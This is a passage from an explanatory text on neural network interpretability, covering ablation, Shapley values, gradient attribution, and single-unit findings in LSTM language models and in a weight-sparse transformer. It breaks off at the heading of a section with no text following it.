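Knowing that a part is necessary also doesn't reveal what it does. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this with a simulated microprocessor, a system that engineers understand completely. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) recount in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* how Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked which games the processor could still boot. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might have called them transistors for that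 game. Jonas and Kording described such results as "grossly misleading" because the transistors perform simple functions that aren't specific to any game. Similarly, silencing a hidden unit might worsen performance only on quotations because they are the only text in the test that needs a long memory.

### Selective units that the network can spare

A unit's selectivity for one class is a poor guide to how much removing the unit harms the network. Morcos and colleagues found this by testing three image classifiers. The smallest had two hidden layers and classified handwritten digits from MNIST. The others were an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They calculated each unit's class selectivity index, set its activation to zero and measured how much the network's error (its loss) rose on test images.

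In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. There was also no sign that selective units mattered more in the ImageNet network. Replacing the selectivity index with mutual information led to similar conclusions.

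These experiments tested selectivity for whole classes. Morcos and colleagues state that they did not test selectivity for simpler features, such as edges or textures, and the results may differ for those. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita in which silencing units that responded strongly to one edge orientation did more damage than silencing less selective units. They also cite work by Dalvi and colleagues, who found the same for units selective for linguistic properties.

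Silencing has a limitation of its own here. It shows what happens when a unit disappears from a network that learned to work with it, not whether the network needed a selective unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. To the usual classification error they added a term for selectivity:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity index of the hidden units. Training minimizes the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. The experiment used 20 networks, trained from different seeds, for each setting.

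In ResNet18, trained on Tiny ImageNet photographs, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was statistically the same as after ordinary training. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at a strong setting ResNet18's accuracy dropped to about 25%.

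To check whether selectivity had instead spread over combinations of units, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of activations with the highest selectivity. The maximum selectivity also fell as they discouraged selectivity in single units, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed.

An image classifier can therefore do well with little class selectivity in its units, but an ordinary network may still rely on its selective units. Leavitt and Morcos also caution that they studied only convolutional image classifiers, so the question remains open for other kinds of network and task.

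### When another unit does the same job

Ablating a useful unit can also make it look useless if another unit can take its place. Amjad and colleagues got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they silenced units one at a time. But when they silenced several at once, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial, according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020).

Some training methods encourage such redundancy. Dropout, for example, switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so the network learns not to depend on all of them being present. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout shares of 10%, 20% and 30%. These networks lost very little training accuracy until the share of silenced units exceeded the dropout share. In such a network, silencing one unit will probably have no visible effect.

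A replacement may not be active until the researcher removes the original. McGrath and colleagues report that silencing one attention head in a language model can cause others to compensate (cited in Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026, *Revealing pathway interactions in network computations with complete path contribution*). Searching the normal activations for duplicates could miss such a backup.

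The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, takes combinations into account. Let $v(S)$ be the network's performance when only the units in the set $S$ are working. The Shapley value of unit $i$ in a network of $n$ units is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all units and $|S|$ is the number of units in $S$. The formula has a simple interpretation. Start with every unit silent and switch the units on one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value is the average improvement in performance at the moment when unit $i$ comes on.

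Suppose either of two units suffices for the correct answer. Performance is 0 with neither and 1 with one or both. In half of the orders unit 1 comes on first and raises performance from 0 to 1. In the other half it comes on second, when performance is already 1, and adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and unit 2 has the same value. Silencing either one alone changes nothing. With ten interchangeable units, each would get one tenth.

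A Shapley value of one half isn't proof of redundancy, because two units that are both necessary get the same value. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also calculate an interaction, which is the joint contribution of two units minus the contribution that each makes while the other is silent:

| | Either unit suffices | Both units are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from silencing one | 0 | 1 |
| Performance with only one working | 1 | 0 |
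| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |

A negative interaction indicates overlap, and a positive one indicates that the units achieve more together than separately.

Shapley values are also equal for interchangeable units and zero for a unit that never changes performance, and they add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every unit silent. Calculating them exactly requires all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ units, so in all but very small networks researchers estimate them from random orders of the units.

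Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values of all 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, using overall accuracy as the measure of performance. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing the 20 random filters mentioned earlier made no difference, so the network depends on the high-value filters in particular. These results do not show whether those filters respond to anything nameable.

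How much a network depends on a few units also varies with its training. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, with and without a penalty on large weights, and removed the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values. Accuracy fell to chance in the networks trained with the penalty but only to 50% in those trained without it, because more neurons contributed to their output. They also found that the size of a neuron's weights is an unreliable measure of its contribution. In networks of up to about 50 neurons trained without a penalty, the two were almost unrelated.

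The choice of $v$ matters as much as the method. If $v$ is overall accuracy, a unit can score well by helping with any part of the task. To test whether a unit signals quotations, a researcher should measure performance on something that depends on recognising them.

### A network that played Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single and combined lesions (ablations of neurons or connections) in a network small enough to examine in detail. The network played Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player moves along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their shots. A separate network compressed each frame into six numbers. The playing network received the numbers for two frames, so that its input reflected which way the shots were moving, and chose one of six actions.

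Simulated evolution determined both the network's connections and their weights. The final network had 51 connections and 19 neurons, of which 12 were inputs, six were outputs and one was hidden. It was the best of 32 candidates and had reached 1,300 points during evolution, but it averaged 337 in later games. An agent choosing actions at random averages 148 and a human player 1,652. The network scored 175 with random noise as input and 129 with its weights shuffled, so it had learned a little about the game.

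The experimenters silenced each neuron by disabling all its connections, and also cut each connection separately. They ran 512 trials per lesion, with 16 games in each. Among the neurons, silencing either input −1 or input −9 did the most damage. Silencing neuron 0, which disabled all 11 of its connections, had little effect, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection.

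Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the neurons and another 1,000 of the connections, which came to about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, and its self-connection ranked first among the connections. Cutting the connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had made little difference on its own, but the connection's Shapley value was large and negative, meaning that on average the network scored higher without it.

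The wiring explains the odd results for the connections. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action", so the agent does nothing whenever it is the most active output. Neuron −4 excites it, but the self-connection is inhibitory and keeps its activity down. The effects of the lesions follow from this:

| Lesion | What happens |
|---|---|
| Self-connection of neuron 0 | Neuron 0 becomes too active, the agent freezes and the score drops |
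| Connection from −4 to 0 | Neuron 0 loses its excitation, and play continues as usual |
| Both connections | Neuron 0 has no excitation left to suppress, and the score recovers |
| Neuron 0 with all its connections | The excitation and the inhibition disappear together, with little effect |

The recovery here requires only a few neurons. Neuroscientists call similar recoveries the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion reverses the harm done by a first. They observed it in cats before finding it in people.

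This mechanism explains the connections better than it explains why neuron 0 as a whole ranks first. Removing the neuron also removes the excess activity that its self-connection prevents, so its high value must depend on what happens when other neurons are missing too. This illustrates a general difficulty with Shapley values: they average over many badly damaged networks, and a unit's contribution to those networks may reveal little about its role in the intact one. Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that the values measure how much a unit contributes, not what it computes, and present them as a guide to where to look next.

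Neuron 0 is an output unit, and this is one network playing one game. Still, a hidden unit with an inhibitory self-connection could produce the same pattern. A researcher who silenced only whole units, one at a time, would conclude that the unit did nothing.

### Activity and contribution

A unit with very low activations can still have a large effect, because later weights can magnify them. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, studied a recurrent network of 36 units that continues an irregular, wave-like sequence of numbers. They calculated a Shapley value for each unit at every time step, using the network's output at that step in place of a performance score. The 36 values for each step add up to the output.

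Unit 32 was almost flat, with activations between −0.0003 and 0.007, but it contributed considerably to the output. Across the 36 units, the correlation between activation and contribution over time ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative. Some units with very similar activations contributed quite differently, partly because units with larger output weights tended to contribute more for the same activation. The rest of the difference comes from the units' influence on one another.

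The researcher should therefore not discard a candidate because its activations are small.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Silencing every unit separately on every input takes one extra run of the network per unit and input. Gradients give a quick estimate for all units at once. The gradient $\partial y/\partial a$ is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly, and software can calculate it for every unit in a single backward pass through the network. If the output followed a straight line, replacing $a$ with $a_0$ would lower it by

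$$y(a) - y(a_0) \approx (a - a_0)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

For zero ablation, $a_0$ is 0, so the estimate is the activation times the gradient. In the first example, where $y = a - 2$, the gradient is 1, so the estimate for an activation of 3 is 3. This is exact, since $y$ falls from 1 to −2.

The estimate fails when the output doesn't change linearly between the two activation values. For example, $y = \min(a, 1)$ rises with the activation until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At $a = 3$ the gradient is 0, so the estimate is 0, but silencing the unit lowers the output from 1 to 0. With a threshold, as in $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2)$, the estimate can be too large. At $a = 3$ it is 3, but silencing the unit lowers the output by only 1.

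Integrated Gradients reduces these errors by averaging the gradient over the whole way from the baseline to the actual activation:

$$(a - a_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\big(a_0 + t(a - a_0)\big)\,dt$$

For $y = \min(a, 1)$, as $a$ goes from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the range and 0 for the rest. Its average is one third, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct answer of 1. This calculation is also correct for the threshold example, because the gradient there is 1 only in the last third.

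When there are several units, the method changes them all together, so it can detect some redundancy. For example, let $y = \min(a + b, 1)$, with both units at 1, so that either alone is enough to keep $y$ at 1. The plain gradient for each unit is 0, and so is the effect of silencing just one of them. If both rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 1 until they reach one half and 0 after that, so each gets a contribution of one half. This equals the Shapley value, though the two methods don't always agree.

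Melander and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the hidden layers of ResNet-50 because activation times gradient tends to fluctuate from one input to the next. In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. A highly active channel could also lower the output, which can't be seen from its activation alone because ReLU activations are never negative.

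Ghorbani and Zou point out that the performance measure must have gradients, which excludes plain counts of correct answers, and that most of these methods explain the output for one input rather than the network's overall behaviour. Gradients are most useful for choosing which units to silence, and the researcher should then actually silence them.

### Contributions along paths

A unit usually affects the output through many routes, and a small total effect can hide large ones that cancel. Liu and colleagues measure each route, or path, separately. The contribution of a path is the product of the gradients along its connections, averaged as the input moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$:

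$$C_{\text{path}} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_L}\cdots\frac{\partial a_2}{\partial a_1}\,\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)\,dt$$

Here $x_i$ is the input number where the path begins, and $a_1$ to $a_L$ are the activations of the units along it. Adding up all the paths through a unit gives the unit's total contribution, and adding up all the paths in the network gives the difference between the network's outputs for $x$ and $x'$.

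In a digit classifier with three layers of 128 neurons, neuron 13 in the first layer was active for images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the network's score for "3". Of the 16,384 paths from the neuron through the next two layers, many raised the score and many lowered it, and the two groups nearly cancelled. Their separate totals were about as large as in cases where the same neuron had a strong overall effect, so a weak signal does not explain its small contribution.

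Liu and colleagues found neuron 13 by looking for a neuron that was often active and whose contribution correlated only weakly with its activation, so it shows that such cancellation occurs but not how common it is. The sizes of the contributions also depend on the baseline, an input of zeros. Path patching can check the result by copying in a value from another input along one path while leaving the unit's other effects unchanged. If the paths cancel, patching a strong one should change the score even when silencing the whole neuron doesn't.

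## Quotation, sentiment and number units in recurrent language models

Three well-known claims about single units come from recurrent language models, which learn to predict the next character or word. The evidence for these claims ranges from coloured printouts to silencing every unit in turn. The models' training included no labels for quotations, opinions or grammar, so a unit that tracks one of these presumably does so because it helps with prediction.

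All three claims concern a type of network called long short-term memory, or LSTM. Besides its output, each LSTM unit has a stored number, the cell state, which it carries from one step to the next:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the cell state at step $t$, $\tilde{C}_t$ is the candidate new content, and $h_t$ is the unit's output. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. The network recalculates the three gates, $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, at every step, and each lies between 0 and 1. If the forget gate $f_t$ is 1 and the input gate $i_t$ is 0, the cell state stays the same. If $f_t$ is 0 and $i_t$ is 1, the candidate replaces it. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state reaches other units. A unit could therefore track quotations by storing 1 at the opening mark, keeping it until the closing mark and then clearing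 it.

### Quotation marks and line position

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained character-level networks on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million characters). The largest networks had about 1.3 million weights, as many as a single layer of 512 LSTM units.

"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" examined units in its best LSTMs by colouring each character in passages of text according to the tanh of one unit's cell state. One unit switched on inside quotation marks. Another started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character until the next newline. In code, other units responded to comments, the brackets after an "if", or the depth of indentation.

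The quotation unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training had adjusted the weights using stretches of only 100 characters at a time. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units develop on shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

This evidence comes from inspection alone. The paper doesn't report how many quotations the unit missed, how often it activated outside quotations, or how many units the researchers looked at before choosing these. The researchers also didn't silence any of these units.

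Karpathy and colleagues show that the network as a whole uses distant context. They compared it with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM was much better at predicting newlines, which occur about every 70 characters. On the Linux code, it was only slightly better at predicting a closing brace when the opening brace was within 20 characters. Its advantage grew for distances up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. The network must therefore keep some record of open braces and line position, but these results don't show whether that record is in a single unit or spread over many.

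Simple control inputs would have tested the quotation unit. In a novel, quoted speech differs from narrative in its wording, and a quotation mark has usually appeared not long before. These inputs separate the explanations:

| Input | Unit tracks being inside a quotation | Unit tracks conversational wording | Unit tracks a recent quotation mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with its quotation marks removed | Off | On | Off |
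| Narrative in quotation marks, 200 characters after the opening mark | On | Off | Off |
| Narrative just after a closing mark | Off | Off | On |

None of these would expose a unit that just switches between on and off at every quotation mark. That takes text in which opening and closing marks don't alternate. When a speech runs over several paragraphs, English novels often put an opening mark at the start of each paragraph and a closing mark only at the end of the last. A unit that just switches would turn off at the start of the second paragraph, in the middle of the speech.

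The line-position unit might track the probability that a newline is about to come rather than the distance from the last one, since the two are correlated in text with lines of about 70 characters. Chapter headings separate the two because they end after only a few characters. If the unit is still high at the end of a heading, it tracks the distance. If the network uses the unit, clamping it at its start-of-line value should make the network predict fewer newlines.

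Later researchers did run controls on a similar unit. In *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018), Kementchedjhieva and Lopez recorded the five inputs that most strongly activated each unit of a character-level model. About 40 units showed patterns that a human reader could interpret. One seemed to recognise complete words, including "according" inside "accordingly". Its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability that the model gave to a space, which suggests that the unit was not just predicting spaces.

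*Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) trained its networks on text without spaces. A classifier that used a single unit found word boundaries in all three languages tested, with much of the accuracy of a classifier that used the whole hidden layer. In the German LSTM, the single unit did better than the full layer on balanced data with new words. The next section describes a quotation detector in a transformer whose connections researchers could trace.

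### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a one-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Training took about a month for one pass through the 38 billion bytes of text.

They then had the network read labelled reviews and took the tanh of each unit's final cell state. They trained a linear classifier on these 4,096 values to predict whether a review was positive or negative. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few units, and closer inspection revealed a single unit that predicted sentiment.

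On IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values form two clearly separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier with all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took the small difference as a sign that this single unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment.

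But the difference only shows that the other units add little to this one. If ten units held the same information, any one of them would do as well as all ten. The classifier used to find the unit has the same weakness. Its L1 penalty can drop duplicates, so its short list may leave out many informative units.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing the sentiment unit and training the classifier again on the rest. They used Radford and colleagues' network and four collections of reviews:

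| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film, short) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film, short) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (film, full length) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 percentage points, and accuracy rose slightly on the Stanford reviews. The classifier without the unit did better than the unit alone on all four collections.

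Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford reviews, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most of them did better than the sentiment unit alone. In another test they removed units in order of their weight in the classifier, and accuracy didn't fall to the sentiment unit's level until only about 100 of the 4,096 were left. Information about sentiment is clearly spread across the layer. But 100 units ought to predict sentiment better than one, so the comparison doesn't show that the sentiment unit is ordinary. When they trained the network again, a strongly predictive unit also appeared, though with the opposite sign.

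Their experiment removed the sentiment unit only from the classifier's inputs, so the unit still worked normally while the network read each review and could pass information to other units. The result therefore shows that the information is redundant, but not whether the network would still work without the unit. Testing that would require silencing the unit during reading and measuring how well the network still predicts words that depend on sentiment.

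Radford and colleagues also intervened in the network, clamping the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews. The samples in the paper are mostly favourable at 1. At −1 they all contain complaints, sometimes mixed with praise. The praise may reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one. This is good evidence that the unit's value affects the output in the expected direction, but the paper doesn't report how many reviews were positive or negative, or include a comparison with other units clamped.

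It is also unclear whether the unit responds to a review's overall verdict or to its closing words, because the two usually agree. Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review and kept the original labels. On the Stanford reviews, the accuracy of the classifier with all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17% with "Wonderful" and to 72.16% with "Terrible". One added word made little difference on the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten added words lowered accuracy to between 50% and 54%.

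When the classifier received each unit's average over the whole review instead of its final value, its accuracy on the Stanford reviews stayed at about 89% with either word. The final values therefore depend heavily on the latest text. These tests used all the units together, so they don't isolate the sentiment unit, but they fit Radford and colleagues' description of it as a running estimate of local sentiment.

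Neither paper measured the unit's activation on minimal pairs with negation, such as "it works" and "it never works". Such pairs would help distinguish a response to meaning from a response to particular words. In GPT-2 small, a transformer, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes sentiment as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many numbers, to which individual neurons contribute. One of these neurons is active on negative words after a contraction of "not", and another on "however" when it follows something negative. The paper calls these examples anecdotal.

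### Number units between subject and verb

An English verb agrees in number with its subject, so "the boys near the car" takes "greet" even though "car" is singular. To predict the right verb form, a network has to retain the information that "boys" is plural after it reads "car". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the units that do this in an existing LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on about 80 million words of English Wikipedia to predict the next word.

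The test sentences came from fixed templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural. The simplest template has nothing between subject and verb ("the boy greets the guy"). Others insert one or more adverbs, or a phrase such as "near the car". The templates with two nouns before the verb cover all four combinations of singular and plural. When the two nouns differ in number, a unit that tracks the latest noun and a unit that tracks the subject make opposite predictions. The network passes a test sentence if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

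Unlike the other two groups, they searched by intervention. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently brought the network to about chance level on the difficult sentences:

| Beginning of the sentence | Intact network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | Small drop or none | Small drop or none |
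| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | Small drop or none | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | Small drop or none |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | Small drop or none |

A small drop here means less than 10%. Silencing unit 776 harms performance only when the subject is plural, and silencing unit 988 does so only when it is singular. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the plural and singular units. Silencing either one has little effect when the verb directly follows the subject.

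Without the templates, a researcher using only natural sentences would probably have found the plural unit and missed the singular one. On a collection of natural sentences, silencing the plural unit, 776, lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but silencing the singular unit, 988, had no comparable effect.

Plots of the gates and cell states show how the two units keep the subject's number. With invented round numbers, the plural unit works like this:

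| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.9 |

At "boys" the unit stores a negative value, and at the next three words the closed input gate keeps the candidate values out of the cell state. If the forget gate had been 0 and the input gate 1 at "car", the cell state would have changed to 0.6 and the unit would have lost the subject's number. In the real units, the input gate isn't quite closed at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number.

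Just before the verb, the output gate opens, and in the example the unit outputs tanh(−0.9), or −0.72. The plural unit has negative weights to plural verb forms, so a weight of −2 would add 1.43 to the score for "greet". In the real network, both units' weights to singular verbs form a separate group from their weights to plural verbs. Two arbitrarily chosen units showed no such separation.

To find what controls the number units' gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict how many phrases are still open at each word, using sentences in which this count was unrelated to the word's position. One of the most heavily weighted units, 1150, has a cell state that rises between subject and verb and drops right after the verb, even when another clause stands between them. It has unusually large positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and unusually large negative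 ones to their input gates. While active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their content and keeps new nouns from overwriting it.

The evidence for unit 1150 comes mostly from these connections and from its activity. Silencing it together with the other units that had large regression weights led to lower accuracy on most sentences with an intervening noun than silencing 1,000 random groups of the same size. That effect is for the whole group, and silencing 1150 alone did not have the dramatic effect of silencing 776 or 988.

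Units other than the two number units also carry information about number. Lakretz and colleagues left those two out, trained a linear classifier on the remaining units at the moment the network read the subject, and applied it to the later words. In sentences whose two nouns differ in number, the classifier still recovered the subject's number for several words. At the second noun, its AUC fell to about zero, so it got nearly every sentence backwards, because the other units had switched to the number of the latest noun.

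Ten of these short-range units have output weights that separate singular from plural verbs, much like those of units 776 and 988. Silencing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than silencing random groups of ten. This explains why the network still performs well without its long-range units when subject and verb are close. The short-range units may also cause some of the network's mistakes, since the long-range units almost always encode the correct number, even when the network picks the wrong verb.

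### Later tests of the number units

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the search in 20 Italian networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Silencing an average of two units, and never more than three, reduced accuracy to chance when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit showed the same pattern of gates and cell states. Seven of these networks used one unit for both numbers, with a negative cell state for singular and a positive one for plural. A few units also carried grammatical gender in the same way.

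With so few units, the network should have trouble storing two numbers at once. The 2020 paper therefore predicted that it would fail on sentences such as "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The network is already storing the number of "boy" when it reaches "farmer", so it should get "knows" right but have difficulty with "watches". The prediction was correct, and the network did worse than chance on such inner verbs. Italian speakers also found the inner verbs harder, but stayed above chance.

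De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, objected that silencing units one at a time misses the effects of combinations, and that setting a unit to zero doesn't necessarily switch off its function. Their method learns which units to change and what values to give them, so that the network prefers the other verb form while its remaining predictions change as little as possible. In the same English network, changing an average of 3.3 units at every step reversed the preference in 99.3% of cases.

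Over 25 runs, De Cao and colleagues' method chose unit 776 every time and unit 988 in 44% of runs, which confirms that the pair Lakretz and colleagues found matters. It also chose four units that Lakretz and colleagues had not found: units 79 and 498 in every run, and two others in some runs. Lakretz and colleagues silenced units to find those the network can't do without, whereas De Cao and colleagues looked for units that can change the verb, which may include some that normally contribute little.

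In transformers, attention can carry the subject's number instead. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes one attention head in Pythia-1B that moves it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and neurons in the next layer that favour or suppress singular or plural forms. Models also differ in how much they depend on a few units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that silencing the 1% of units that responded most to various grammatical patterns in seven language models reduced accuracy by an average of 0.76% to 20.91%, depending on the model.

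The three original claims compare as follows, with the later tests included:

| | Quotation and line-position units | Sentiment unit | Number units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by | Reading coloured text | Weights of a classifier with an L1 penalty | Silencing each of 1,300 units |
| Control inputs | None | Positive or negative words added to reviews, tested on all units together | Every combination of singular and plural for the two nouns |
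| Intervention | None | Clamping while the network wrote reviews, and removal from the classifier only | Setting to zero, and later replacement with learned values |
| Surviving claim | The units follow quotations and line position in the passages shown | The unit predicts sentiment well and influences what the network writes, but other units carry the information too | The units carry the subject's number past another noun, and the network relies on them to do so, while other units handle short distances |

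## Quote-detecting neurons in transformers with few connections

In an LSTM layer of 512 units, every unit receives signals from all the others. This makes it hard to trace why Karpathy and colleagues' quotation unit switches on, or how it affects the next character. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by training small transformers with very few connections. They then traced how one of these models chooses the quotation mark that ends a string in Python code.

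### Training with most weights at zero

A transformer layer consists of attention and a block of ordinary hidden neurons called the MLP. Both read from and add to the residual stream, a list of numbers that the network keeps for each token. Each number in the list is called a channel. In a standard, or dense, transformer, each neuron has one weight for reading each channel and another for writing to it. Most of the experiments use 2,048 channels, so a dense neuron would have 4,096 weights.

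Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They began with a dense model and usually lowered the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. A neuron in these models has a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), while one in an ordinary network has thousands.

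Neurons should be easier to interpret in a transformer with few connections, because spreading information over many channels takes more weights. Suppose 50 neurons depend on whether a string began with a double quote. They need 50 weights to read this from one channel, but 5,000 if it is spread over 100 channels. A dense model has those weights anyway, whereas a sparse model would have to take them from other uses. Superposition, the storing of more features than there are units, is also harder in a sparse model because separating overlapping patterns takes many connections. A researcher can also look up every input to a sparse neuron.

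The training data was also simple. The models learned from Python code that larger OpenAI models had written, and some of that code was deliberately plain and repetitive.

### How the model closes a string

A Python string can begin with a single or double quote, but it must end with the same kind. In the test, the model is given code that breaks off inside a string and has to choose between the two closing quotes. The inputs come in pairs that differ only in the opening token, a parenthesis followed by a single or double quote.

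To find the parts of the model that do this, Gao and colleagues used a pruning program that learns which nodes to keep. A node is a neuron, a channel inside attention, or a residual channel at a point where some part of the model reads or writes it. The program searches for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. It fixes all other nodes at their mean activation over the training text. The remaining nodes and the connections between them are the circuit.

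The circuit starts with two neurons in the model's earliest MLP. The diagram by Gao and colleagues labels neuron 863 a double quote detector and neuron 2790 a single quote detector. Both write to two residual channels. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of opening quote, so it detects quotes in general. Channel 460 is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it tells them apart. (The paper's text calls these two channels neurons, but the diagram shows that they are residual channels.) With invented round numbers, the calculation is:

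| Token | Neuron 863 | Neuron 2790 | Channel 985 (sum) | Channel 460 (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quote | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Any other token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attention head in a later layer then copies the quote type to the end of the text. For each earlier position $j$, the head calculates a key $k_j$, which helps to determine how much attention the position gets, and a value $v_j$, which is the information to copy. The position making the prediction supplies a query $q$. The head's output is a weighted average of the values:

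$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{q k_j}}$$

Here the key comes from channel 985 and the value from channel 460. Suppose the query is 6 and the text has ten tokens, one of which is an opening double quote. That token gets a weight of $e^6/(e^6 + 9)$, or 0.98, so the output is 0.98. For a single quote it would be −0.98. The model predicts a double quote if the output is positive and a single quote if it is negative. The other tokens have a value of zero, so with 200 tokens the output would shrink to 0.67 in size but keep its sign.

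The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, or edges. The count works out as follows:

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels carrying the opening token, each read by one neuron | 2 | 2 |
| The two neurons, each writing to both channels | 2 | 4 |
| Channels 985 and 460 as the neurons write them | 2 | 0 |
| The same channels as the attention head reads them | 2 | 2 |
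| Query, key and value | 3 | 1 |
| Channel 83, which receives the output | 1 | 0 |

The query has no incoming edge because it is practically constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value for all the training text, the model's loss rose by only 0.000026 per token.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit just by following connections, without a task to guide the search. The model is an older one with 118 million weights, including those that are zero. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* notes that its training differed somewhat from the method in the paper.

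### Testing the circuit inside and outside the task

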